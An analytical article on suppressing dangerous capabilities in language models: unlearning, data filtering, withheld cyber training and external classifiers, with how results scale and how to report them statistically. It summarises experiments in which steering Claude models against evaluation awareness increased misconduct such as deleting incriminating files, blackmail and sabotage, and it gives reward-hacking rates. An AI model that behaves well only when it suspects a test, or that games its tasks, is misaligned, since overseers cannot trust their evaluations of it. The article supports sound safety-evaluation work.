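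An activation longer than the target would have to shrink, by 84% if its length is 40 and the target's is 6.5. Each layer adds its output to the running total from earlier layers, so the layers being trained would have to cancel most of what earlier layers had contributed. That is a likely reason for the failure, but the experiment does not establish the cause. Dang and colleagues also added noise to the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured how much it changed the output of later layers. Deeper layers were less sensitive, which suggests that an intervention at a deeper layer must change the activations more to do the same damage.

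Their solution, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed coefficient with a multiple of the original activation's length:

c = β × ‖h₀(forget)‖

With β set to 5, an activation of length 2 gets a target of length 10, and one of length 40 gets a target of length 200. From layer 11 onwards, scaling the target this way lowered average accuracy by 15.6% more than RMU did on biology questions and by 9.6% more on cybersecurity questions. It also did better in the early layers, where RMU already worked. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Zephyr-7B with the intervention at layer 7.

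| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

Part of the improvement at layer 7 may come from pushing the activations harder. If the original activation is longer than 1.3, multiplying its length by 5 gives a target length above 6.5. Dang and colleagues found that raising c in ordinary RMU lowers scores on both dangerous and general knowledge, and Adaptive RMU did lower the MMLU score by another 1.8 points. The results in the later layers are better evidence that scaling the push helps, because RMU with a fixed coefficient barely worked there.

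If activations get longer as models grow, a fixed coefficient will make suppression look harder in larger models. If they get shorter, it will look easier. Scaling the push to activation length should remove most of this effect, although the best β might still differ between models. Dang and colleagues tested four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, so they demonstrated the problem across layers but not across model sizes. Glarou and Jaggi rescaled the push at every size, but they didn't measure how much a fixed coefficient would have changed their results.

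RMU also leaves most of the model's weights unchanged. Dang and colleagues trained only the chosen layer and the two before it, so an intervention at layer 7 changed three of the model's 32 layers. Knowledge stored in the other 29 stays there, even if disrupted activations keep the model from using it. In a model with more layers, three would be a smaller share, and perhaps easier to work around.

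The paper's explanation of why RMU resists some jailbreaks is consistent with this. Automated attacks often search for a string of tokens to add to a dangerous request, using gradients to estimate which changes will help. After RMU, activations on dangerous requests land near the same point whatever the wording, so the gradients are almost useless for finding those changes. This makes the search harder but doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

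### Steering three Claude models

Anthropic applied a similar intervention to several frontier models in its tests for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test might behave worse in real use, so Anthropic found directions associated with that suspicion and pushed the activations the opposite way while the model ran. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describe different versions of the experiment.

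| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | Ten sparse autoencoder features and four contrasts between prompts | Several sparse autoencoder features and four kinds of contrast, some using different prompts |
| Strength | Adjusted by hand, and lower in long conversations | 0.25 times the average activation length at the middle layer |
| Tests | Opportunities for misconduct, research sabotage, financial crime and automated audits | Automated audits, research sabotage, framing someone for crimes, blackmail, deceiving users, flattery and biology questions |

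The contrasts came from pairs of prompts. For example, Anthropic subtracted the activations for a statement that the model was having a conversation from those for a statement that it was being tested. The features had labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream".

In 100 scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave, Sonnet 4.5 never did so without steering, and it said it suspected a test in over 80% of them. Steering with any of the directions made it mention testing less often. Some directions also led to misconduct, such as deleting incriminating files, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random features at the same strength led to none, which is good evidence that the content of the directions mattered. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without steering.

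Steering raised misconduct from zero to a few percent in 50 research-sabotage scenarios, but misconduct stayed at zero in the financial-crime scenarios. In automated audits, where another model leads Sonnet 4.5 through a long scenario, steering along several directions made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to go along with harmful instructions.

The changes in Opus 4.5 were smaller. Steering usually made it mention testing less often in the audits and misbehave modestly more. Random features had a similar but weaker effect, so some of the change probably came from disturbing the model in any way. Steering didn't change how often it sabotaged research or framed someone for crimes, but some directions slightly increased blackmail. Several directions increased deception and flattery while others reduced them, and random features sometimes changed these scores by as much.

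Anthropic also checked whether evaluation awareness or refusal was masking Opus 4.5's biology knowledge. Steering against either one had no significant effect on the model's scores on practical biology questions. This is modest evidence that neither was masking knowledge on that test, though the model could still have hidden knowledge that this steering doesn't affect.

Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness influences Opus 4.5 noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5, but warns that the two experiments are not "apples-to-apples". Differences in training, rather than size, are an obvious possible explanation. Anthropic suspected that some of Sonnet 4.5's training had made it more alert to tests, and removed that material for Opus 4.5, including scenarios that deliberately offered a chance for serious misconduct. The experiments also differed in steering strength and in some of the steering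 directions and tests. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' parameter counts, so outsiders can't calculate how the effect changes with size.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes another round of steering against evaluation awareness. That model is much more capable than the company's earlier ones, but its training data and post-training also differed. The comparison therefore covers three models that differ in many ways at once, not three sizes of the same model.

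Anthropic repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, saved partway through training. Before steering, this snapshot mentioned testing less often than the later one did, and steering increased its misconduct more, in some cases beyond Sonnet 4's rate. The two snapshots presumably have the same number of parameters, so further training alone can change how strongly a model responds to the same kind of steering. A similar difference between a small model and a large one therefore need not come from size.

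## What released frontier models show about limiting capabilities

Some companies have tried to limit specific capabilities in models far more capable than those in the filtering and unlearning experiments. These cases could show whether results from small models hold in frontier models, but only if the company also tested a version without the limit. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's announcements and its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

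### Testing safeguards on Claude Opus 4.7

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing the risks of AI in cybersecurity. It planned to test new cyber safeguards on less capable models first and use what it learned to prepare for a broad release of Mythos-class models. When it announced Claude Opus 4.7, the first of these less capable models, Anthropic said it had also "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities during training, meaning to reduce them more than other capabilities.

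The safeguards are classifiers that detect and block requests for prohibited or high-risk cyber work. Running them on Opus 4.7 can show how often they miss an attack or block a legitimate security researcher. Much of these results should apply to a stronger model because they depend on what users ask for, but some may not, since a stronger model can do more with a request that looks harmless. The system Anthropic later used for Claude Opus 5 begins with a probe that reads the model's activations, and developers would presumably have to refit such a probe for each new model.

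The attempt to reduce capabilities is closer to the suppression that researchers test in small models. In its announcement, though, Anthropic doesn't name the method, say whether the released model includes the result, or give a score for a version trained without these efforts. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi reported the following cyber results from the system card, which compare Opus 4.7 with other models but not with a version trained without these efforts.

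| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147, partial success | 22.8% | 45.2% | not given |
| Firefox 147, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Cybench is a set of security challenges. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. In the Firefox test, the model tries to turn known crashes in an old version of the browser into working exploits.

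Opus 4.7 was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at difficult software engineering, yet its CyberGym score stayed level. This might mean that the attempt to reduce its cyber capabilities worked, if the score would otherwise have risen with coding skill. But the rate of partial success on Firefox doubled, and Cybench scores were already too close to the maximum to rise much. Finding out what Opus 4.7 would have scored otherwise would require testing a version trained without the attempted reduction.

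Comparing Opus 4.7 with Mythos Preview gives only weak evidence about whether limiting a capability works, because Mythos Preview is more capable in general. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 puts Opus 4.7 at 154.1 on an index of general capability, Opus 4.8 at 155.5 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. The models produced full Firefox exploits in 1.2%, 8.8% and 72% of trials respectively. The ability to write exploits may increase steeply over this range, in which case Opus 4.7 would have scored far below Mythos Preview even if Anthropic had not tried to limit that ability.

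### Blocked requests and missing skill

A low score can mean that the model lacks the skill, that it refuses to use it, or that an external filter stops the request. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper and less capable model released in June 2026, shows how much a filter can lower a score. With safeguards off, Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym. Its skill was the same with the default safeguards on, but Anthropic reports that it then scored zero on CyberGym, the Firefox test and a third test called OSS-Fuzz.

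Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, also released in June, have the same weights. Mythos 5 is available to a few trusted partners, while the public gets Fable 5, which has extra classifiers. When the classifiers detect cybersecurity work, Opus 4.8 answers instead. As a result, Anthropic finds that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Mythos 5 wrote a full Firefox exploit in 221 of 250 trials, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8.

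Unlike the Opus 4.7 case, this pair allows a comparison of the same model with and without the limit. But the limit lies outside the weights, so the comparison can't show whether suppression works on a large model. Anyone who stole the weights would have Mythos 5. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 the same way in September 2026, as one model with two levels of safeguards.

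Fable 5 also limits help with building frontier language models. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies most willing to break the terms would have gained the most from doing so. The classifiers are meant to detect work such as building pretraining pipelines, setting up distributed training or designing AI chips. Anthropic expects most AI research to be unaffected.

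The first version of this limit worked differently. The system card came out on June 9, 2026, and according to a changelog entry dated June 11, Anthropic had switched to a safeguard that falls back to an Opus model. The entry doesn't explain how the first version worked, but it describes the new one as "no longer different in nature" from Fable 5's other safeguards. It also mentions a deleted footnote about the alignment of models that had the first version, and concerns about how that version affected the model's welfare. These details suggest that the first version changed how the model responded.

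If it did, it was closer to capability suppression than a fallback is. It would also have been harder for outsiders to evaluate, because a poor answer could have come from the limit or from an ordinary mistake. With a fallback, another model answers, and researchers can test that model's ability separately. The changelog gives no measurements of how much either version reduced the help a developer could get.

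### Claude Opus 5 and the training it didn't get

Anthropic took another approach with Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, 2026. "We did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks," Anthropic writes in the system card. Quartz (2026) reported that Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities (79.4% compared with 80%), but turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

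The system card gives the same figures, which come from OSS-Fuzz, a test that Anthropic built from open-source software in a Google project of the same name. The model gets about 830 starting points in 228 projects, with no hints about where the flaws are. On each target it can earn one of five grades, depending on how much control it gains over the program. The models earned any grade on 79.4% and 80% of targets, but the lowest grade requires only a certain kind of crash. They earned the top grade on 4 and 13 targets, so even Mythos 5 reached it on less than 2% of them.

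With counts this small, two equally good models would still produce a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 about one time in 20. The Firefox test is better evidence of a gap. Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of trials and Mythos 5 in 90.0%, but Opus 5 wrote full exploits in only 52.4%, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5.

SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presented the gap as deliberate, because it had avoided training Opus 5 on offensive cyber tasks. This might explain the gap, but the results for other models make that hard to establish. The table combines figures from the Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 system cards, all measured with the external safeguards off. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in exploiting flaws in part of the Chrome browser, and CyScenarioBench tests multi-step attacks.

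| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any grade | 54.5% | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with top grade | 0 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, at least partial success | 13.2% | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 0% | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 0 | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, solved | 3.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

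The two cards give conflicting results for Opus 4.8 on OSS-Fuzz. The Opus 5 card says Opus 4.8 scored on 38.5% of targets, while the Sonnet 5 card says it failed on 38.5%. The Sonnet 5 card is probably right, because it also describes Sonnet 5, which scored on 54.5%, as slightly weaker than Opus 4.8 on this test. The table therefore gives 61.5% for Opus 4.8, which makes Opus 5's improvement over it about 18 points rather than the 41 implied by the Opus 5 card.

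According to Quartz, Anthropic also withheld cyber training from Opus 4.8. Even so, Opus 5 wrote six times as many full Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8 and about 50 times as many on ExploitBench. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 differ modestly in partial success and much more in full exploits, as do Opus 5 and Mythos 5. A difference in general ability can evidently produce this pattern without any difference in cyber training. Partial success is easier, so stronger models all score near the top on it, but they still differ in how many full exploits they write.

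Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 in general ability and does better on some tests. That makes a specific weakness at writing exploits more plausible, but general tests may not capture a real difference in ability. In biology, Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on automated tests, yet Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model. And if Mythos 5 had no special cyber training either, withheld training can't explain the gap in exploit writing.

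The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an early version of Opus 5 against simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts. In a similar network with basic security added, it got one step further than any earlier model, though on average it completed fewer steps than the two Mythos models. These simulations have no active defenders, and success depends on chaining together common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, which is a different skill from writing a new exploit for a browser. Even if withholding training did limit Opus 5's ability to write such exploits, the model could still attack small, poorly secured networks once it had a way in.

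### When a skill comes from general ability

The Sonnet 5 system card makes almost the same statement as the Opus 5 card. Anthropic writes that it did not deliberately train Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and that any cybersecurity skill the model has "likely comes from general improvements in capability". Anthropic left out training aimed directly at this skill, but kept the training in ordinary programming and debugging that the skill also depends on.

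Among released models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 come closest to testing whether this approach carries over to a stronger model. Sonnet 5 wrote no full Firefox exploits in 250 trials, and Opus 5 wrote 131. A developer who saw only the Sonnet 5 result might have concluded that a model without cyber training can't write exploits, which would have been badly wrong for Opus 5.

Sonnet 5's score of zero did not predict the capability that remained in Opus 5. The scores also don't show how much withholding cyber training reduced capability in either model. There may be a floor effect in Sonnet 5, which might have scored zero even with the training. Opus 5 might have scored the same with the training, or much higher. The two models also differ in more than size.

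One result for Sonnet 5 does look like a loss of skill. It reproduced 52.7% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, reproduced 65.2%. With 1,507 tasks, that difference is too big to be chance. But Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on the other three tests in the card. On OSS-Fuzz, for example, it scored on 54.5% of targets, compared with 31.6% for Sonnet 4.6.

Refusals might explain the CyberGym result. In separate tests on cybersecurity-related coding tasks, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused legitimate ones more often. Anthropic ran CyberGym with "all safeguards turned off", but the card doesn't make clear whether this removed the model's trained tendency to refuse or only the external classifiers. The card also doesn't report how many of the failures were refusals. A count of refusals,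 or a run with a version trained only to be helpful, would show whether Sonnet 5 had lost any skill.

Anthropic could measure the effect of withholding cyber training from Opus 5 without a second pretraining run. It could give that training to a copy of the model, then test the copy and the original with the same tools and the same amount of computing time. The difference in their scores would be that effect. Anthropic could also measure how much training it takes to recover the capability by training the copy until it matched Mythos 5. It could repeat this with Sonnet 5, on tests that include some easier steps, to see how the effect changes with capability.

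Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026. Its Transparency Hub describes Sonnet 5.5 as a cheaper complement to Claude Opus 5.5 that is especially good at fixing bugs. That skill is closely related to finding vulnerabilities.

### The filtering result from gpt-oss

Anthropic's cases mostly involve withheld training and external filters. The one negative report on data filtering in a large released model concerns gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) found one implementation of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. The review contrasts this with O'Brien and colleagues' success at 6.9 billion parameters, and suggests that whether filtering works may depend on the details of how developers do it.

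The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters, but the result isn't clear evidence that filtering fails at scale. The review covers it in a single sentence, without describing what the filter removed or how Wallace and colleagues measured its effect. "Ineffective" could mean that the filtered model knew as much about the target domain as an unfiltered one, perhaps because the filter missed too much text. It could also mean that a little further training restored the capability, which would be a finding about how much training recovery takes.

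The review finds that filtering out a whole area of science seems to protect a model better than filtering out a niche topic. If the gpt-oss filter had a narrow target, a small model trained on the same data might also have kept the capability. Training one small model on that data and another on unfiltered data would help separate the possible causes. If filtering also failed in the small model, the problem would probably be the filter or its target. If it worked, model size and any differences in later training would become more likely explanations.

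According to the review, such comparisons are difficult because developers often leave out of their model cards how much data they filtered and how much computing power they used to filter it. Publishing the weights of gpt-oss only partly solves this problem, because outsiders have no unfiltered version to compare it with.

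## Whether similar-looking results can be left out

Researchers who test a suppression method on a small model sometimes repeat part of the test on a larger one. If the same pattern appears, they may write only that the results were qualitatively similar, and leave out the numbers or move them to an appendix. Readers can't tell from that description how well the method works on the larger model, which is usually what they need to know.

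### The case for leaving them out

A paper that prints every result can make the important ones hard to find. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compares 12 unlearning methods on four models and three benchmarks. Its main table of WMDP results covers one model, and an appendix covers the other three. The appendix also includes eight more variants of the methods, which did not materially change the main trends. Readers lose little because they can still look up the numbers.

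Tests on larger models also take a lot of computing. Ataee and Triantafillou ran their largest model, Qwen3-32B, on only some of the benchmarks because the full set exceeded their computing budget, and they based one of its measurements on 50 text samples instead of 200. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), a study of why models repeat themselves, used 1,000 test items instead of 16,000 for the models in its appendix, which makes the standard error about four times as large. Both papers state what they cut, so readers know that the results for those models rest on less data.

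A claim about the direction of an effect also needs less evidence than a claim about its size. A fairly small test can show that a larger model's score falls, but showing that it falls by about as much as a small model's takes many more questions.

These are good reasons to run a smaller test on the larger model, but weaker reasons to leave out results that researchers already have, because four scores fit on one line of a table.

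### What similarity supports

Qualitatively similar results on a small model and a larger one support the claim that an effect has the same direction in both, but not that it has the same size. They support a ranking of competing methods only if researchers ran all the methods on both models, and Li and colleagues, for example, never ran the weaker ones on Yi-34B. They can't show that a model is safe enough to release, because that depends on how much capability remains.

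Effects in the same direction can differ greatly in size. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, and removes a direction in the activations that carries much of this influence. At the chosen layer and token, the removal weakened the influence in every model listed here:

| Model | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18% |
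| Qwen3-8B | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52% |

The removal eliminates most of the effect in the smallest model but less than half of it in the others, even though a researcher could fairly call these results qualitatively similar. The models come from different families, so size may not be the reason for this difference.

Similar rankings don't establish how large an effect is either. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) taught models facts in one language, made them unlearn those facts, and tested whether the languages that gained the most access during learning also lost the most during unlearning. When only the questions were in another language, the rank correlations were at least 0.86 for all three models and all three methods. The paper warns that such values reflect similar rankings, "not percentages removed". When the answers were in another language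 too, even the agreement in rankings depended on the model, with a correlation for RMU of 0.74 in one model and 0.35 in another.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers test a small model and a large one before and after suppression, using a separate set of 500 questions for each of the four scores. The numbers are invented.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 60% | 80% |
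| Score after | 40% | 66% |
| Drop, in points | 20 | 14 |
| 95% interval for the drop | 14 to 26 | 9 to 19 |

The claim that both scores fell is well supported. Even with only 100 questions per score, the interval for the large model's drop would run from about 2 to 26 points, which is still above zero.

The drop in the large model is 6 points smaller. To find the uncertainty in that difference, researchers add up the uncertainty in all four scores:

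standard error = √[Σ p(1 − p) / n]

Here p is each score written as a fraction and n is 500. The result is 4.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about −14 to +2 for the difference between the drops. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes a drop about 14 points smaller for the large model than for the small one, so the researchers can't conclude from this result that the two effects are similar.

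After suppression, the large model also still scores 66%, more than the 60% the small model scored before suppression. If 60% was high enough to justify suppressing the capability in the small model, 66% is too high in the large one.

### Testing for equivalence

A test with too few questions will rarely find a significant difference, even when the true difference is large. Researchers who want to claim that two effects are about the same size need an equivalence test. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains that this kind of test puts the burden of proof on the claim of equivalence.

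The usual method is called two one-sided tests. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. If the margin is 5 points, they then try to reject two possibilities:

- The large model's drop is smaller by 5 points or more.
- The large model's drop is larger by 5 points or more.

Researchers can claim equivalence only if they reject both the hypothesis that the difference is −5 or lower and the hypothesis that it is +5 or higher. With the usual 5% error rate for each test, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5.

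In the worked example, the 90% interval runs from about −13 to +1. The researchers can therefore rule out that suppression is 5 or more points stronger in the large model, but not that it is 5 or more points weaker, which is the possibility that matters for safety. More questions would help them show equivalence only if the true difference is less than 5 points. If it were zero, they would need about 3,000 questions per score for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, whereas 100 were enough to show the direction of the effect.

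Some comparisons need fewer questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used a margin of 2 points on a set of 1,037 questions. Most of the models scored above 90%, where results vary less, and each comparison involved two scores instead of four. On a set of 77 questions, which was too small for that margin, the paper tested only for significant differences.

The choice of margin can decide whether two results count as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of model designs by their loss. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. Researchers should therefore choose the margin before they see the results and explain the choice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies its margin of 5 points on the grounds that the gap between its groups of models was 30 to 48 points. In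 the worked example, a margin of 5 points is a quarter of the small model's drop, and may be too wide if the developer has little room below its safety limit.

Two results can also be practically equivalent even when the difference between them is statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models' scores differed significantly between the versions, but by no more than 4.8 points, so the paper treats the two versions as practically equivalent.

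### Asking the same questions each time

Researchers usually give the same questions to both models, before and after treatment. The calculation above then overstates the uncertainty, because some questions are easy for every model and others are hard for all of them. Instead, researchers can calculate one value for each question:

d = (large before − large after) − (small before − small after)

Each term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of d is still −6 points, but its standard error is now the standard deviation of d divided by √500.

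Suppose 22% of the small model's answers change from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, while for the large model the figures are 16% and 2%. The four scores are the same as before. If the changes in one model are unrelated to those in the other, the standard error falls from 4.2 to 2.7 points and the 95% interval becomes about −11 to −1, so the difference is now statistically significant. If both models tend to start failing the same questions, the interval is narrower still. Researchers who ignore the pairing could therefore miss a significant difference in their own data.

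Pairing accounts only for the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If another training run would have given a different result, the true uncertainty is larger. It can also be larger when questions are related. *M-GATE* (2026) acknowledges that its pooled translation results treat items as independent even though the same English sentence recurs across languages. A biosecurity test with twenty questions about one virus would have the same problem.

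### Comparing the claims with the numbers

If a paper gives the numbers in an appendix, readers can check its claim that results are similar. For example, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) tests its predictions on models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and reports "the same qualitative behavior" in Qwen2.5-14B. One matching result is the lack of a significant correlation between two measures of similarity. A non-significant result alone is weak evidence that there is no correlation, but here the correlation is 0.019 with a p-value of 0.297. If this was the standard test on independent pairs, those figures imply about 3,000 pairs and a 95% interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.05. The correlation is close to zero, so this part of the claim holds up.

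The appendix also lets readers check the setup. It describes layers 24 and 36 as roughly one-third and two-thirds of the way through the model, but Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so they are halfway and three-quarters of the way through. This error may not change the result, but readers could not have noticed it if the paper had only said that the larger model behaved similarly.

Other results agree on the direction of an effect but not on how large it is. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found that steering had a positive effect in all five of its models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The effect was 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B and 4.5 in Llama-70B, on the same scale, and the 95% intervals are far apart. The paper claims only that steering still works in large models. It doesn't infer a trend with model size, because the models come from different families and it tried few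 settings on them.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) is less cautious about a gap between two models, which it describes as consistent with their difference in size. Steering toward joy had an effect of 0.549 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.415 in a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi model. But the 95% interval for the gap, calculated from the paper's own intervals, is about −0.06 to 0.33, so there may be no real gap. In a third model, the effect was 0.022 and its interval included zero. The paper treats this model as a special case and not simply a failed replication, but it reports the result, so readers can reach a different conclusion.

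Sometimes only part of a pattern carries over. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) identified neurons that make models repeat themselves. Switching them on greatly increased repetition in Gemma-7B, but switching them off reduced it less than in Gemma-2B. A summary saying that the neurons play a similar role in both models would omit the second result, which is the one that matters for suppression. Likewise, saying only that Krishnan and colleagues saw the same effect of frequency at every model size would be true, but would omit that their larger models kept more of the biographies.

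Identical scores can also have different causes. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested how models use tools when their weights are stored at lower precision. In one test, an 11-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model, run at different precisions, both scored zero out of ten. The larger one never called a tool and often refused to act, citing a prohibition. The smaller one made unexpected tool calls in all ten attempts. In a suppression experiment, two models could get the same score even though one refuses and the other lacks the knowledge.

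Qualitative labels can exaggerate differences too. Ataee and Triantafillou sort unlearning methods by whether they change a model's sensitivity to the target text more than its sensitivity to related text it should keep. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed sensitivity to the target text by 7.05% and to the related text by 6.04%, so they call its effect partially localised. For Adaptive RMU, the figures were 6.43% and 6.62%, so its effect falls into a worse class, "collateral dominant". But the uncertainty on each figure for related text is more than one percentage point, so the evidence that the two methods differ in this respect is weak.

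### Leaving out an invalid test

Researchers also leave out results because a test didn't measure what it was supposed to. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025), which covers one of the company's smaller models, leaves out the full results of scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. Anthropic says that Haiku 4.5, "similarly to Claude Sonnet 4.5", often said that it might be in a test. All the scenarios were variants of three basic stories, so Anthropic expects that the model recognised the test even when it didn't say so.

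Anthropic mentions the similarity to Sonnet 4.5 because both models recognised the test, not as a substitute for the missing scores. That recognition makes their good behaviour weak evidence, so printing a near-perfect score could have misled readers. Anthropic does say that the model almost always behaved well, and that the handful of bad cases may have come from misunderstanding the scenario. It reasons that bad results would have been a warning even though good ones offer little reassurance. That is sensible, but Anthropic could also have reported how often the model mentioned being tested in these scenarios, as it did for its main automated audit, where the figure was about 9%.

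Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic relies on similarity more directly. It reserved the study of internal activations for its most capable models, so it didn't examine Haiku 4.5's. It argues that Haiku 4.5's awareness of being tested is very unlikely to be hiding urgent problems, partly because an internal examination of "the similar Claude Sonnet 4.5" was encouraging. The two models behave alike in many of the card's tests, but not all. The table shows rates of reward hacking (finding a shortcut that technically completes a task) and of unequal treatment of opposing political views.

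| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking on coding tasks that invite it | 6% | 1% |
| Reward hacking on impossible tasks | 30% | 53% |
| Unequal political answers, standard mode | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Unequal political answers, standard and extended thinking | 10% | 3.3% |

The two models had about the same average rate of reward hacking, as Anthropic reports, but Haiku did worse on one kind of task and better on another. Their political results match in one mode but differ when the models have time to reason. Similarity on one test is therefore limited evidence about another, though these results don't show that Haiku's internals would have looked worse than Sonnet's.

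Anthropic published dangerous-capability test scores for the version of Haiku 4.5 that did best on most of the tests, not the version it released. It says the released version was not significantly different. That doesn't prove the two are equivalent, but the published scores are mostly the more worrying ones, so leaving out the others is unlikely to make the model look safer than it is. Researchers who test several suppressed versions of a model could likewise publish the scores of the version that retains the most of the suppressed capability.

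Some omissions can be explained in a sentence. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* leaves a privacy measure out of its WMDP results because the measure isn't defined for that benchmark. Rathi and Radford gave a similarly clear reason for leaving out their smaller models' exam scores: a floor effect.

### How omissions bias the evidence

Leaving out results is more harmful when the decision to omit them depends on what they show. Suppose that many teams run the worked example with separate questions for each score, and that the true difference between the drops is 6 points. About 70% of the teams would find no statistically significant difference. Suppose those teams write only that the results were similar, and the rest print their numbers. The printed differences would average about 11 points, nearly twice the true difference, because only an unusually large difference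 reaches significance in a test of this size. Readers who count the written claims instead would conclude that suppression works about equally well on both models.

If ten of these teams published their numbers, combining them would give a 95% interval about 5 points wide, compared with 16 for a single team. With an average difference of 6 points, the interval would run from about −9 to −3, enough to show that suppression is weaker in the large model. This is the main answer to the argument that repeated patterns add little, since a result that may add little by itself can still help settle the question when combined with others.

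Even honest researchers can introduce this bias, because they hope the method they developed works on larger models and they usually decide what counts as similar after seeing the results. They can reduce it by choosing the models, measures and margin in advance, and by committing to publish the scores whatever they are.

A short statement can replace similar-looking results when it claims only that the direction was the same, the numbers are available elsewhere, and no conclusion about scale or safety depends on them. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) does this well. Its appendix gives the full results for all three models, with a statement that an effect found in Llama 3 is not unique to one family of models but varies in pattern and size. When the larger model is the one people will use, its results need more than a short statement.

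### A minimum report

A useful report on two models needs each model's scores with and without the intervention, the intervention strength, the uncertainty, the harm to retained capabilities, and the reason for any omission. These fit in a small table like the one below, which completes the worked example with more invented figures.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Target score, untreated | 60% | 80% |
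| Target score, treated | 40% | 66% |
| Drop, with 95% interval | 20 (14 to 26) | 14 (9 to 19) |
| Retained score, before and after | 58% → 57% | 74% → 70% |
| Intervention strength | Learning rate 0.0001, best of 20 tried | Learning rate 0.00005, best of 5 tried |
| Left out | Nothing | Recovery test not run because of cost |

When researchers explain an omission, they should say whether they never ran the test or ran it and withheld the result. They can usually publish scores without publishing dangerous test questions. The Haiku 4.5 card, for instance, gives scores on virology tasks but not the tasks themselves.

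This table shows that the large model lost less of the target capability than the small one and more of what it was supposed to keep. A stronger intervention might therefore do too much damage before it suppressed the capability as much as in the small model. The table also shows that the researchers tried only five settings on the large model, so a better one may exist, and that nobody knows how much of the capability further training would restore.
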